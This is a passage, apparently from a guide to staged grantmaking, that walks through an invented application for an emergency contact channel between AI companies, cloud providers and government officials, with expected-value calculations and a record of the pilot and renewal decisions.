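Staged grants suit preparedness work particularly well because much of it can be tested long before anyone knows whether the emergency will come.

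### One application from screening to renewal

In this invented example, a former telecoms manager asks for $800,000 to run a crisis-contact channel for two years. AI companies, cloud providers and government duty officers could use its staffed line and checked contact list to reach one another in an emergency.

| Stage | Money | Evidence the funder asks for | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
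| Screening, one hour | None | Who would call, who would answer, and what they do now | Nobody at any company or agency has heard of the idea |
| Investigation, two weeks | $10,000 for an outside reviewer | Written interest from users, other funders' plans and the main assumptions | A government is about to open the same channel |
| Pilot, six months | $100,000 | Results of surprise calls, and a working way to confirm who is calling | Too many missed calls, or fewer than two companies join |
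| Main grant, 18 months | $700,000 | A joint drill and a log of every real call | The drill fails twice for the same reason |
| Renewal | To be agreed | Decisions that the channel changed, and who would run it otherwise | Somebody else can do the job as well |

At screening, the grantmaker ignores the application's claim that the channel will "strengthen global resilience" and calls two of the people named in it. One, who works at a cloud company, says she spent three hours during a recent incident looking for the right person at an AI developer. Her account is enough to justify two weeks of work.

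The outside reviewer, a retired ambulance controller, likes the staffing plan but notices that a hoaxer could use the channel to order a shutdown, which the applicant had not considered. The funder also learns that two other foundations like the idea but won't fund it first, so the project probably would not happen soon without this grant. Before the pilot begins, the funder and the applicant write down their predictions and what would count as failure.

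At this point the funder thinks there is a 30% chance that the team can build a channel that works. Using the value formula, the funder values a working channel at $3 million and a failed one at nothing. Paying the whole $800,000 at once would have an expected net value of only $100,000. But suppose the funder pays for a $100,000 pilot first, and that a team that can build the channel passes the pilot 90% of the time, while a team that can't passes 20% of the time. The funder then has a 41% chance of paying the other $700,000. The expected cost falls to $387,000, the expected benefit is $810,000, and the expected net value rises to $423,000. Most of the improvement comes from not paying for the main stage of a channel that would never have worked.

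The pilot goes fairly well. Staff answer 17 of 20 surprise calls in time, and three companies join instead of the five the applicant predicted. Nobody fools the new identity check. The funder's confidence that the team can do the job rises from 30% to 66%, so the channel is now worth about $2 million on average. The funder pays the team's salaries for an extra month while it decides, so nobody has to look for another job.

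Meanwhile a sprint project has asked for the same $700,000 to find and fix weaknesses in the systems that companies are about to release. The funder thinks the sprint is worth $10 million if the decisive systems arrive before 2030 and nothing otherwise. The sprint and the channel are therefore worth the same if the chance of arrival before 2030 is about 20%. Before the pilot, when the channel was worth only $900,000 on average, any chance above 9% would have favoured the sprint. Passing a test can therefore change the funder's choice as much as a new forecast can.

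If the funder's plausible range for that chance were 25% to 50%, it should choose the sprint, even though the channel meets every requirement. If the range were 5% to 15%, it should choose the channel. Its actual range of 10% to 35% doesn't settle the choice, so it considers the rest of its portfolio. It already supports four projects that are useful only if AI arrives soon and nothing that would help with a slower emergency, so it funds the channel. A funder with the opposite portfolio should choose the sprint, provided there is evidence that the sprint could finish before the systems came out.

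Eighteen months later, the log lists eleven real calls. Nine were routine, and one was a mistake. In the remaining call, an AI company reached a cloud provider at night, and the provider suspended a group of rented machines within an hour. The provider's staff think this would otherwise have taken until morning. Nobody knows whether the time saved mattered, and the funder gives the channel only modest credit for it. The first joint drill failed because a ministry had changed its duty roster without telling anyone, but the second worked.

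The team asks for $500,000 a year for three more years. A government agency now says it will open its own line in about a year, so the funder can be confident of the grant's value only for that year. The funder offers $500,000 for one year and asks the team to raise half of any later budget from donors whose money does not come from AI companies. It also pays for two of the agency's staff to work night shifts on the existing line, and sets a date for a final set of surprise calls that the agency must answer by itself.
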